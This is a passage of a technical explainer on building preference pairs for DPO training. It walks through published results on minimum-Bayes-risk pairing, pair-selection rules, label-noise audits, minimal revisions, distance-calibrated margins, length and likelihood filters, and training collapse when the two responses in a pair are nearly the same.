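S(y) = (1/n) · [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, yₙ)]

where u(y, yᵢ) measures how good y would be if yᵢ were the correct translation. In statistics, "risk" means expected loss. If the loss is the negative of u, the translation with the highest average agreement has the lowest risk.

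The table shows invented agreement scores for four translations. It leaves out each translation's comparison with itself, which adds about the same amount to every total.

| Translation | With A | With B | With C | With D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bank raised its rates | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B: The bank increased its rates | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C: The bank has put up interest rates | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 | 0.53 |
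| D: The shore lifted the prices | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.17 |

Best-worst pairing would choose A and reject D, and nobody would have to supply a correct translation.

Scoring each translation by its agreement with the other samples avoids some of the problems with likelihood. An empty output can be the most probable translation of a sentence, but a model rarely samples it, and it would agree with almost nothing else in the pool. Scattered errors also lower a translation's score because the other samples do not share them, but an error that most of the samples share raises the score.

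Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR scores to build preference pairs. They used BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a reference, to measure agreement. An MBR system normally has to sample and compare many translations for each sentence. Eight samples need 56 comparisons and 32 samples need 992. The training aimed to get the same quality from one ordinary beam search.

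The training largely worked. BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 60.3 on BLEURT when it translated Chinese news into English with beam search. Choosing among 32 samples by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) raised the score to 63.4. After preference training, the model reached 63.9 with beam search alone.

### Four rules for turning a ranking into pairs

Eight ranked translations form 28 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues tested four rules for selecting among these pairs. In this table, rank 1 is the best translation, and the higher-ranked member of each pair is the chosen response.

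| Rule | Pairs from eight ranked translations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | 1–8 | 1 |
| Best-middle-worst | 1–4, 4–8 | 2 |
| Consecutive pairs | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–7, 7–8 | 7 |
| Consecutive pairs with a stride of 2 | 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 | 3 |

The stride is meant to keep the model from learning distinctions between translations of nearly equal rank. Yang and colleagues used strides of 2, 4 and 8 for pools of 8, 16 and 32 samples, which gives three pairs per sentence for every pool size.

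They sampled the translations at a temperature of 0.7, using Chinese sentences from a 2020 test set, and trained for one pass through the pairs. These are the BLEURT scores on the 2021 test set:

| Rule | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best-middle-worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Consecutive pairs with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

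Consecutive pairs did worst with 16 and 32 samples, but the stride rule scored 0.2 lower than they did with eight. The differences among the other three rules are small and could be noise. Best-worst pairing held steady as the pool grew, although it did worse with larger pools in some later experiments.

Yang and colleagues label these results as BLOOMZ, which scored 59.6 before training. But the best-middle-worst score with eight samples matches their main result for BLOOMZ-mt, which started at 60.3, so the label may be a mistake. Relative to either baseline, consecutive pairs from 32 samples gained less than one point, while best-worst pairs gained about four.

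#### Why consecutive pairs may do worse

Unreliable labels are one plausible cause, since neighbours in a ranking of 32 are very close. The DPO gradient suggests another. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half. Write ∇1 for the direction that raises the log-likelihood of the top-ranked translation fastest, ∇2 for the second, and so on. The updates from seven consecutive pairs are then proportional to

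(∇1 − ∇2) + (∇2 − ∇3) + … + (∇7 − ∇8) = ∇1 − ∇8

Each translation in the middle is chosen once and rejected once, so its contributions cancel, leaving only the update from the best-worst pair.

The rules give increasingly different weights as the margins grow. Suppose the margin between the top and bottom translations has reached 4, spread evenly over the ranking. The best-worst pair has a weight of 0.02 and has almost stopped affecting the model, while each of the seven consecutive pairs has a margin of 0.57 and a weight of 0.36. With 32 samples, each of the 31 consecutive pairs has a margin of 0.13 and a weight of 0.47, so the policy keeps moving away from the reference model.

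Yang and colleagues also kept the batch size fixed, so one pass through 31 pairs per sentence took 31 times as many training steps as one pass through the best-worst pairs. Any difference in results could therefore come from including closely ranked pairs or from training for longer. Using the same number of pairs for each selection rule would have been a fairer test.

#### Repetitive output at small β

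The comparison of the four rules used only BLEURT, which had also ranked the training pairs. Another experiment shows why that is a problem. Yang and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt on pairs from the stride rule with different values of β, the penalty constant in DPO. They added two measures that were not used to build the pairs. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET is another neural network that rates translations.

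| β | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

At small β, the model's output became repetitive. BLEU and COMET fell sharply, but BLEURT stayed higher than at β = 0.7, so choosing a model by BLEURT alone would have selected one of the worst. To reach a margin of 4, the gap between a pair's log-likelihoods must move by about 6 units at β = 0.7 and by 40 units at β = 0.1, so a small β gives the policy much more room to exploit the scorer's weaknesses.

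Training can also fail when the ranking adds little information. After extra supervised training, BLOOMZ-mt scored 76.9 on BLEURT for French to English with beam search, and MBR over eight samples raised the score to only 77.3. Training on best-worst pairs lowered BLEURT to 76.4. BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3 because the model generated too much text.

### From translation to instruction following

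Good answers to an open request can differ much more than good translations of a sentence, so agreement between them is harder to measure. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) replaced BLEURT with Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to judge responses. This model rated each response from 1 to 5 several times, each time with a different sample as the reference answer, and the average rating became the response's score.

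They fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 3,000 example conversations. For each of 3,000 new prompts, they sampled 12 responses, paired the best with the worst, and trained with DPO. They did this three times, using new prompts and the latest model in each round. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with Prometheus scoring each response alone.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and Wu and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation.

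| Training | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.18% | 8.24% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Three rounds, responses scored alone | 6.40% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Three rounds, responses scored by MBR | 8.86% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

The rejected responses contributed to the gains. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model only on the best response in each pool, it reached 6.48% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, compared with 8.86% for DPO. Adding a middle response doubled the number of pairs but barely changed the AlpacaEval score, at 8.88%, and lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.14 to 5.97.

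Wu and colleagues suggest that judges are more accurate when they have a reference answer, and that averaging their ratings reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Averages are also finer-grained than single ratings. If twelve responses each get one rating from 1 to 5, some must tie, which can leave the choice of best or worst partly to chance.

A better direct scorer may remove MBR's advantage. In a test without training, Wu and colleagues used different scorers to pick the best of 30 responses from five Llama models. MBR with Prometheus raised the average MT-Bench score by 0.28 over greedy decoding. Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that scores each response alone on a continuous scale, raised it by 0.34 and needed far fewer evaluations.

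### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

Developers still use the best-worst rule. In the 2026 LLM-jp-4 pipeline outlined earlier, Liu and colleagues applied it to four samples per prompt. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each response directly, without MBR. The conditions for keeping a pair differed between helpfulness and safety:

| Condition | Helpfulness, scored 1–10 | Safety, scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | Above 6 | Above 3 |
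| Gap between best and worst | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Length of the longer response | At most 1.5 times the shorter | At most 1.5 times the shorter |

Each minimum gap is a quarter of its scale's range or slightly less, although the safety minimum looks less strict. Only 1,193 of the smaller model's 154,561 pairs came from the safety prompts.

With four samples and whole-number scores, ties are common. If several responses shared the top score, the team picked one at random as the chosen response. If several shared the lowest score, it used at most two as rejected responses. Helpfulness scores of 9, 9, 6 and 6 can produce two pairs with the same chosen response. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7 produce no pairs because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 3, 2 and 2 produce none because the top score is too low.

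The length limit can exclude a pair with a very clear difference in quality, such as answers of 600 and 1,000 tokens with scores of 9 and 2.

LLM-jp-4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Liu and colleagues told the judge to focus on the final answer and not to penalise differences in reasoning length. However, the DPO loss uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, so training also changes the probability of the reasoning.

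Using gpt-oss-120b as the judge carries a further risk, because it had also written most of the answers in the supervised fine-tuning data and filtered them for quality. The policy had therefore already been trained to imitate its judge. It may have learned any consistent mistakes that gpt-oss-120b makes, and the judge may then reward them. Liu and colleagues compared the finished models with other developers' models, but they did not test a different judge or pairing rule.

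### Dependence on the scorer

The main objection to best-worst pairing is that it selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality. In the example with eight responses, the top and bottom scores were 4.0 apart, but the expected difference in true quality is 2.0. The other 2.0 is scoring error, because a response is more likely to rank first if the scorer has overrated it.

Random errors like these vary from prompt to prompt and tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias does not. If a scorer overrates confident answers, the top response to every prompt will tend to be a confident one, and a larger pool offers more extreme examples to choose from.

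Wu and colleagues found that changing the scorer could remove nearly all the benefit. When they measured agreement with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, the smaller model's AlpacaEval score rose only from 5.18% to 5.42% after three rounds of training. It reached 8.86% when they used Prometheus as the scorer.

#### An audit of existing labels

Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair of five public datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to check how often it agreed with the datasets' labels. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often with Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response is a program with deliberately inserted bugs.

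The share of wrong labels may differ from 20–30%, because the reward model makes mistakes too and some pairs are so close that neither order is clearly right. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of only 59–68% for that dataset.

The same level of agreement is compatible with very different amounts of labelling error. Suppose the labels and the reward model agree on 75% of pairs and make their mistakes independently:

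| Accuracy of the reward model | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 95% | 22% |

FsfairX and the TuluDPO labels probably don't make independent mistakes, because FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback and TuluDPO contains pairs from it. The reward model may have learned some of the errors it was supposed to detect, which would inflate its agreement with the labels. A second reward model gave a similar spread of score differences on two of the datasets, but this does not show that it disagreed with the same pairs.

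The disagreement is also not an error rate for best-worst pairing, because the datasets combine several ways of building pairs. Djuhera and colleagues created the HelpSteer pairs themselves from average human ratings.

Their training experiments give better evidence that the disagreement matters. They trained two models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each dataset with and without the pairs that FsfairX ranked the other way. Removing those pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.46 to 1.54 points. The removed pairs were therefore probably less useful than the rest, although a control that removed the same number at random would make this more certain.

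The gains do not show whether those labels were wrong or the responses were too similar in quality to rank reliably. Training on the same pairs with their labels reversed would help distinguish the two explanations. If most of the labels were wrong, this should work better than leaving the pairs out. If most of the pairs were near-ties, reversing the labels should make little difference.

Agreement with a reward model was not enough to make a good dataset. When Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets and filtered them only by agreement with FsfairX, the Llama model averaged 51.74, compared with 53.96 when trained on unfiltered TuluDPO. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was 13.82 rather than 22.66. The average rose to 56.04 when they also selected for well-written prompts and high-scoring chosen responses, and restored tasks that the filters had cut back too far.

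## Matching the two responses so that little differs but quality

A correct label shows which response is better, but not why. If the chosen responses are also longer, more heavily formatted or written by a different model, training may reinforce those features instead of the ones that made the responses better. Some researchers therefore try to make the two responses in each pair differ only in quality.

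Each DPO training step moves along ∇C − ∇R, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response. The effects of features that both responses share largely cancel, while the effects of features that differ remain. Differences that vary in direction from pair to pair mostly average out. For example, if the chosen response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, training has little overall effect on length. But if most chosen responses are longer, training pushes the model towards longer responses, even if the judge never considered length.

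Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 6,725 school-level maths problems from GSM8K, using human-written solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model wrote repetitive strings of meaningless calculations.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in each of 200 pairs, then between the model's answers before and after training. The two sets had similar distributions, so features that often separated chosen from rejected responses also tended to separate the trained model's answers from the original's.

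### Minimal revisions

One way to match two responses is to write one by editing the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this with CLAIR, a method described in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. A stronger model lightly revises the policy's response, and the revision becomes the chosen response while the original becomes the rejected one.

GPT-4-turbo revised answers from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team prompted it to act as a teacher improving a student's answer. It had to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, copy everything that needed no correction, and not mention the revision. The team discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

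In one example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one paragraph and three in the next. The revision corrects the count and keeps the outline, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so the pair differs in style as well as accuracy.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to test the method. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in at least one.

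| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's response | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama responses | The worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two responses by other models | The worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's response | 24% | 1,607 |

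CLAIR pairs are the closest on both measures, but the revisions are hardly minimal. On average, the character edit distance between a revision and its original is only 12% lower than the distance between two Llama samples.

The team trained Llama on each dataset with several losses. One was their own APO-zero, which in the notation used earlier is

loss = −σ(β · [C − C₀]) + σ(β · [R − R₀]).

Its separate terms raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected response, whereas DPO acts only on the difference between the two changes. The table shows the gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints.

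| Dataset | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

CLAIR has the best result on both versions, but only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, it does much worse than the on-policy judge on the June version and about as well on the August version. On this evidence, a team that uses DPO has little reason to create revisions instead of judging pairs of samples.

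CLAIR's 3-point lead over the on-policy judge with APO-zero is also uncertain. It amounts to about 30 of the June version's 988 questions, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. More than half of CLAIR's improvement over the original model came from trivia questions, while its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval, the best model trained on on-policy judge pairs gained 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the best CLAIR model.

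The comparison with "stronger preferred" is better evidence for matching. In both datasets GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama the rejected ones, yet CLAIR did far better with either loss. Low-quality chosen responses are unlikely to explain the gap, because when the team fine-tuned Llama on the chosen responses alone, GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers raised the score by 2.45 points in June and its revisions by only 0.65. The fresh answers worked less well when contrasted with Llama's responses, probably because they differed from them in so many ways unrelated to quality.

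CLAIR reduces how much of the text differs because of its source, but it doesn't remove that difference, since every chosen response still contains some of GPT-4-turbo's writing and no rejected response does.

### The distance-calibrated reward margin

Revisions require a stronger model. Huang and Goyal instead score how well matched existing responses are. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the quality gap by the distance between the responses:

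DCRM = (σ(g) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here g is the quality gap, e the edit distance and p the difference in log-likelihood. The 1 prevents division by zero. For small gaps, σ(g) − 0.5 is almost exactly g/4, so doubling the gap doubles the score. The gap is meant to estimate how much of the difference is useful, and e + p the total difference.

They applied the score to three common types of pair, all built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

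- Same source: one model writes five responses, and the reward model picks the best and the worst.
- Mixed sources: Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct write one response each, and the reward model picks the better one.
- Fixed labels: the responses are the same as in the mixed pairs, but Gemma's is always chosen because Gemma is the stronger model.

These are the averages with LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct as the reference model. The last column shows DCRM multiplied by 100,000.

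| Pairs | Edit distance | Difference in log-likelihood | Quality gap | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, LLaMA-3.2 itself | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 7.53 |
| Same source, Gemma | 370 | 85 | 0.017 | 3.15 |
| Same source, Mistral | 526 | 176 | 0.021 | 1.68 |
| Mixed sources | 542 | 228 | 0.020 | 1.17 |
| Fixed labels | 542 | 228 | 0.010 | 0.44 |

Fixed labels halve the average gap because the reward model scored Mistral's response higher in about 30% of the pairs, and those gaps now count as negative.

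The experimenters trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO. AlpacaEval figures here are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard figures are also win rates against a version of GPT-4, but on harder prompts.

| Training pairs | LLaMA-2: AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | LLaMA-3.2: AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.57 | 5.41 | 8.90 | 14.15 | 4.66 | 10.88 |
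| Same source, the policy itself | 22.36 | 5.55 | 16.67 | 22.80 | 5.01 | 18.88 |
| Same source, Gemma | 15.89 | 5.50 | 11.57 | 24.57 | 4.99 | 15.91 |
| Same source, Mistral | 15.49 | 5.40 | 10.42 | 19.43 | 4.91 | 16.03 |
| Mixed sources | 14.13 | 5.52 | 10.55 | 20.01 | 5.01 | 13.61 |

Across these and other datasets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. For AlpacaEval, the correlations of its components were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the difference in log-likelihood and 0.43 for the quality gap. DCRM therefore predicts improvement slightly better than the difference in log-likelihood alone.

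These correlations don't establish that matching caused the improvement. The policy's own responses had the highest DCRM, but being on-policy may have helped for other reasons. Same-source pairs also had the advantage of being selected from a larger pool.

### Always choosing the stronger model's response

Huang and Goyal describe the models trained on fixed labels as worse than the starting models, but their figures are more mixed. Each cell below shows the score before and after training.

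| Policy | Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Gemma over Mistral | 12.57 → 13.26 | 10.43 → 8.99 | 5.41 → 5.24 | 8.90 → 6.68 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Gemma over LLaMA-3-8B | 12.57 → 14.02 | 10.43 → 9.53 | 5.41 → 5.63 | 8.90 → 10.62 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Gemma over Mistral | 14.15 → 10.31 or 17.79 | 15.34 → 8.20 or 13.79 | 4.66 → 4.54 | 10.88 → 14.94 |
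| Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA-3-8B over Mistral | 16.07 → 16.81 | 10.31 → 16.15 | 4.80 → 4.53 | 5.40 → 6.23 |

The two sets of AlpacaEval scores for LLaMA-3.2 come from conflicting tables. The lower pair is in the main results, but the full results in the appendix list those scores under training on Gemma over LLaMA-3-8B. The raw win rate fell in both sets, but the length-controlled rate may have fallen or risen.

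Training with fixed labels improved Arena-Hard scores in three of the four cases. But when the responses were identical, fixed labels consistently produced lower length-controlled AlpacaEval scores than reward-model labels. LLaMA-2 also did worse on tests with known answers after training on Gemma over Mistral. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 23.28% to 18.62%, and its MixEval-Hard score fell from 24.55 to 20.55.

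Some of the damage showed in its writing. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were parts of emojis and most of the others were formatting marks. Gemma used such tokens more than Mistral did. Average response length also fell from 1,502 to 1,166, which helps explain why the raw AlpacaEval score dropped while the length-controlled score rose.

Style is probably only part of the explanation, because the reward model disagreed with about 30% of the fixed labels. In the pairs that preferred Gemma to LLaMA-3-8B, the average quality gap was 0.022 instead of 0.010, and LLaMA-2 did better on all four measures. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the poor results from preferring Gemma to Mistral. Labelling by source can also work well, even when both sources are weak models, as a later section describes.

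### Selecting the best pair from a pool

Best-worst pairing selects a pair only by its quality gap. Huang and Goyal propose computing DCRM for every pair in a pool and keeping the one with the highest score. They call this best-of-N² pairing, since N responses have N × N ordered combinations. It needs no extra samples or reward-model scores, and the log-likelihoods it uses are available from sampling.

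Consider two pairs with values close to the LLaMA-3.2 averages before and after this selection:

| | Quality gap | Edit distance | Difference in log-likelihood | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.040 | 430 | 120 | 0.0100 / 551 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pair B | 0.035 | 350 | 60 | 0.00875 / 411 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Best-worst pairing would take A. Best-of-N² pairing takes B, which loses an eighth of the gap but a quarter of the total distance.

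The next table compares the two rules on the same pools of responses. In each cell, the first score comes from pairs with the largest gap and the second from pairs with the highest DCRM.

| Pool | LLaMA-2: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LLaMA-3.2: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own responses | 22.36 → 22.41 | 16.67 → 16.07 | 22.80 → 24.77 | 18.88 → 20.25 |
| Mistral's responses | 15.49 → 17.42 | 10.42 → 10.99 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 16.03 → 16.62 |
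| Gemma's and Mistral's responses | 16.20 → 16.82 | 11.98 → 11.75 | 21.72 → 24.53 | 17.84 → 19.17 |

AlpacaEval scores improved in all six comparisons, and in three more with Gemma-2B-IT. These results are stronger evidence for matching than the correlations because the source of the responses stays the same within each comparison. But most of the gains are small, and Arena-Hard scores fell slightly in two cases. The main results show a bigger effect of DCRM selection for the last pool because the baseline there is pairs that used one sample per model. LLaMA-2 gains 2.69 points on AlpacaEval over that baseline, instead of 0.62.

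Increasing the pool of LLaMA-2's own responses from five to eight raised its AlpacaEval score only from 22.41 to 23.35, perhaps because the responses were already similar.

The quality gap was still essential. Without it, selecting LLaMA-2's closest pairs by combined distance gave an AlpacaEval score of 14.81, and selecting by edit distance alone gave 13.97, barely above the untrained model's 12.57. With the quality gap kept, removing the log-likelihood term gave 22.10 and removing edit distance gave 24.04, so using either distance with the gap worked about as well as using both.

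### Where the score favours near-duplicates

Suppose two responses differ by one token, are equally likely under the reference model and have a quality gap of 0.001. That gap is about a fortieth of the average for LLaMA-3.2's pairs and could easily be reward-model noise. The score is

0.00025 / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴,

about six times the score of pair B. To match it at the same distances as pair B, a pair would need a gap of about 0.21, five times the LLaMA-3.2 average. Best-of-N² pairing would therefore prefer a nearly meaningless one-token difference to almost any substantial improvement in a longer answer. Near-duplicates can harm training, so this is a weakness in the formula.

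In an appendix, Huang and Goyal list two properties of DCRM. First, it rises with the gap when distance is constant and falls with distance when the gap is constant. Second, it always has the same sign as the gap. Neither property addresses the problem of near-duplicates, which arises because DCRM gives higher scores to small distances and has no minimum gap or distance to limit this effect.

Near-duplicates didn't dominate the datasets, since the selected LLaMA-3.2 pairs still had an average edit distance of 356. But a minority of very close pairs may have strongly affected the DCRM averages. Putting the average gap and distances for the selected LLaMA-3.2 pairs into the formula gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, while their average DCRM was 11.5 × 10⁻⁵. A difference this large would arise if some pairs had much smaller distances than the rest. Those could be near-duplicates or short answers. A minimum quality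 gap, like the one Liu and colleagues used for LLM-jp-4, would remove the least reliable of them.

### Controlling length

Length is the easiest difference to control. A limit on the length ratio, such as the 1.5 that Liu and colleagues used, removes extreme cases but can leave a consistent bias. If every chosen response were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, every pair would pass and the model could still learn to write longer answers.

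Balancing length across the dataset can make it less useful for predicting the label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a medical reward model in *Quark Medical Alignment*, because their annotators tended to favour short answers when judging correctness and long ones when judging completeness. They grouped the training examples by length and balanced how often they sampled from each group. The same approach could work for DPO pairs. Individual pairs would still differ in length, but the differences would no longer consistently favour one side.

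### Keeping likelihoods within a band

DCRM penalises differences in log-likelihood gradually, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, set fixed limits for models that answer questions about images. They generated both responses with the same model but varied its visual input. For one type of pair, the model produced the chosen response from the image plus an enlarged crop of the important region, and the rejected response from a copy with that region partly erased. For the other type, it produced the rejected response from the image with added noise.

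They kept a pair only if the chosen response's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's was between −0.174 and 0.208. The formula uses whole-response log-likelihoods, but the reported perplexities imply per-token averages. If so, the limits would allow a total difference of roughly −17 to 21 between two 100-token responses. The limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the team's data, so they remove only outliers and keep most pairs. These limits and a loose limit on perplexity together reduced the set from 5,733 pairs to 5,446.

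To check the filter, the team gave Qwen3-Max good and bad human answers to the same questions and asked it to grade both responses in each pair. It identified 510 pairs with a poor chosen response or a reversed label. These made up 9% of all pairs but 82% of the 287 that the filter removed. Extreme differences in likelihood were a good sign of a bad pair in this dataset, although 274 of the identified pairs passed the filter. The ablation experiments removed each pair type and parts of the training method, but not the filter, so they don't show whether filtering improved the final model.

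Zhang and colleagues also offer an argument against matching by revision. If a small edit changes the gradient only slightly, then ∇C and ∇R nearly cancel and the training step is weak. Assuming that gradients change smoothly as the text changes, they prove an upper limit on the size of the step that shrinks as the edit distance shrinks. That assumption may fail when a single token reverses an answer's meaning. Still, the cancellation that removes irrelevant differences can also leave the model little to learn from.

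### The nearest response that is reliably worse

Another rule avoids DCRM's weakness by requiring a reliable difference in quality before taking distance into account. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to train a model that recommends how to rewrite web pages so that AI search engines cite them more prominently. A recommendation is any combination of 15 strategies, such as adding statistics or cutting filler.

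For each page, the team tested up to 50 combinations and generated five search answers with each. The combination with the highest average prominence became the chosen one, provided it was significantly better than leaving the page alone. To find the rejected combination, they calculated

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

for every lower-scoring candidate. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the chosen combination and the candidate, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. A candidate was eligible if t was above 1.860. Among the eligible candidates, they rejected the one that differed from the chosen combination in the fewest strategies.

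Suppose the chosen combination scores 30 and every standard error is 1:

| Candidate | Strategies that differ | Average score | t | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 29 | 0.71 | No |
| B | 2 | 26 | 2.83 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 20 | 7.07 | Yes |

Best-worst pairing would reject C, and choosing the closest candidate regardless of quality would reject A. This rule rejects B.

Some of the rejected combinations were probably no worse than the chosen ones, because the test is less strict than it looks. With five answers per combination and a threshold of 1.860, about one in twenty candidates that are just as good as the winner will still pass as worse. The team also compared many candidates with a winner that may have ranked first partly by luck, then broke ties in distance by taking the smallest eligible t. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but also leave fewer close candidates.

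Sourirajan and colleagues did not compare this rule with other ways of selecting pairs, but they tested what the responses should contain. When each response was only a list of strategies, DPO lowered the prominence score from 24.12 to 23.92. When each response also included an explanation that a larger model had written with access to the test scores, DPO raised the score from 29.27 to 32.62. The rule had matched the pairs on recommended strategies, but the larger model wrote the explanations for the chosen and rejected combinations independently, so the full responses could differ considerably in wording. The explanations also gave DPO more text from which to learn the difference between the combinations.

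## What happens when the two responses are nearly the same

Matching removes irrelevant differences from a pair, but training can badly damage a model when the two responses are almost the same, either in wording or in the model's internal representation of them. DPO can then lower the probability of both responses, and the lost probability sometimes goes to text with the opposite meaning.

### Beam search against greedy decoding

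Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to improve their summarisation pairs. Their standard method used a random sample as the rejected summary, which for GPT-J was close to gibberish. To see whether a better one would teach the model more, they used GPT-J's greedy output instead.

The table shows the results for Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, scored here out of 100. The third column compares the two summaries in each pair, and the last compares the trained model's summaries with the dataset's own.

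| Chosen | Rejected | Overlap within the pair | AlignScore after training | ROUGE-L after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | Sample at temperature 5 | 7.40 | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | Sample at temperature 5 | 9.00 | 90.57 | 26.87 |
| Sample at temperature 5 | Beam search | 7.40 | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 43.24 | 51.96 | 0.87 |

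A ROUGE-L of 0.87 means the model's summaries had almost nothing in common with the dataset's. Even GPT-J's samples at temperature 5 scored 8.73. AlignScore, a measure of factual support, is probably unreliable for text this degraded, although the model's score of 51.96 looks less bad.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the two summaries were too similar and confused the model. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, though, because training also lowered the probability of greedy summaries, which the model was very likely to write. The quality gap was smaller too. GPT-J's greedy summaries had scored less than 6 points below its beam search summaries on AlignScore, so the greedy summary was probably the better one in many pairs.

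The reversed pairs in the fourth row partly address this confound. Their rejected response was the beam search summary, which is usually even more probable than the greedy one, and the model kept nearly all its ability. Lowering the probability of a likely response is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The control is imperfect, though, because a pair with one garbled response loses its influence on training very quickly. A better control would pair two probable summaries that share little wording.

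### What cancels in a close pair

Two identical responses always have the same log-likelihood, so their implicit margin stays at zero and so does the gradient difference ∇C − ∇R. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) notes that such a pair only adds a constant to the loss. In DPO, the constant is 0.693. An exact duplicate wastes computation but does no harm, so the risk does not simply grow as the responses get closer.

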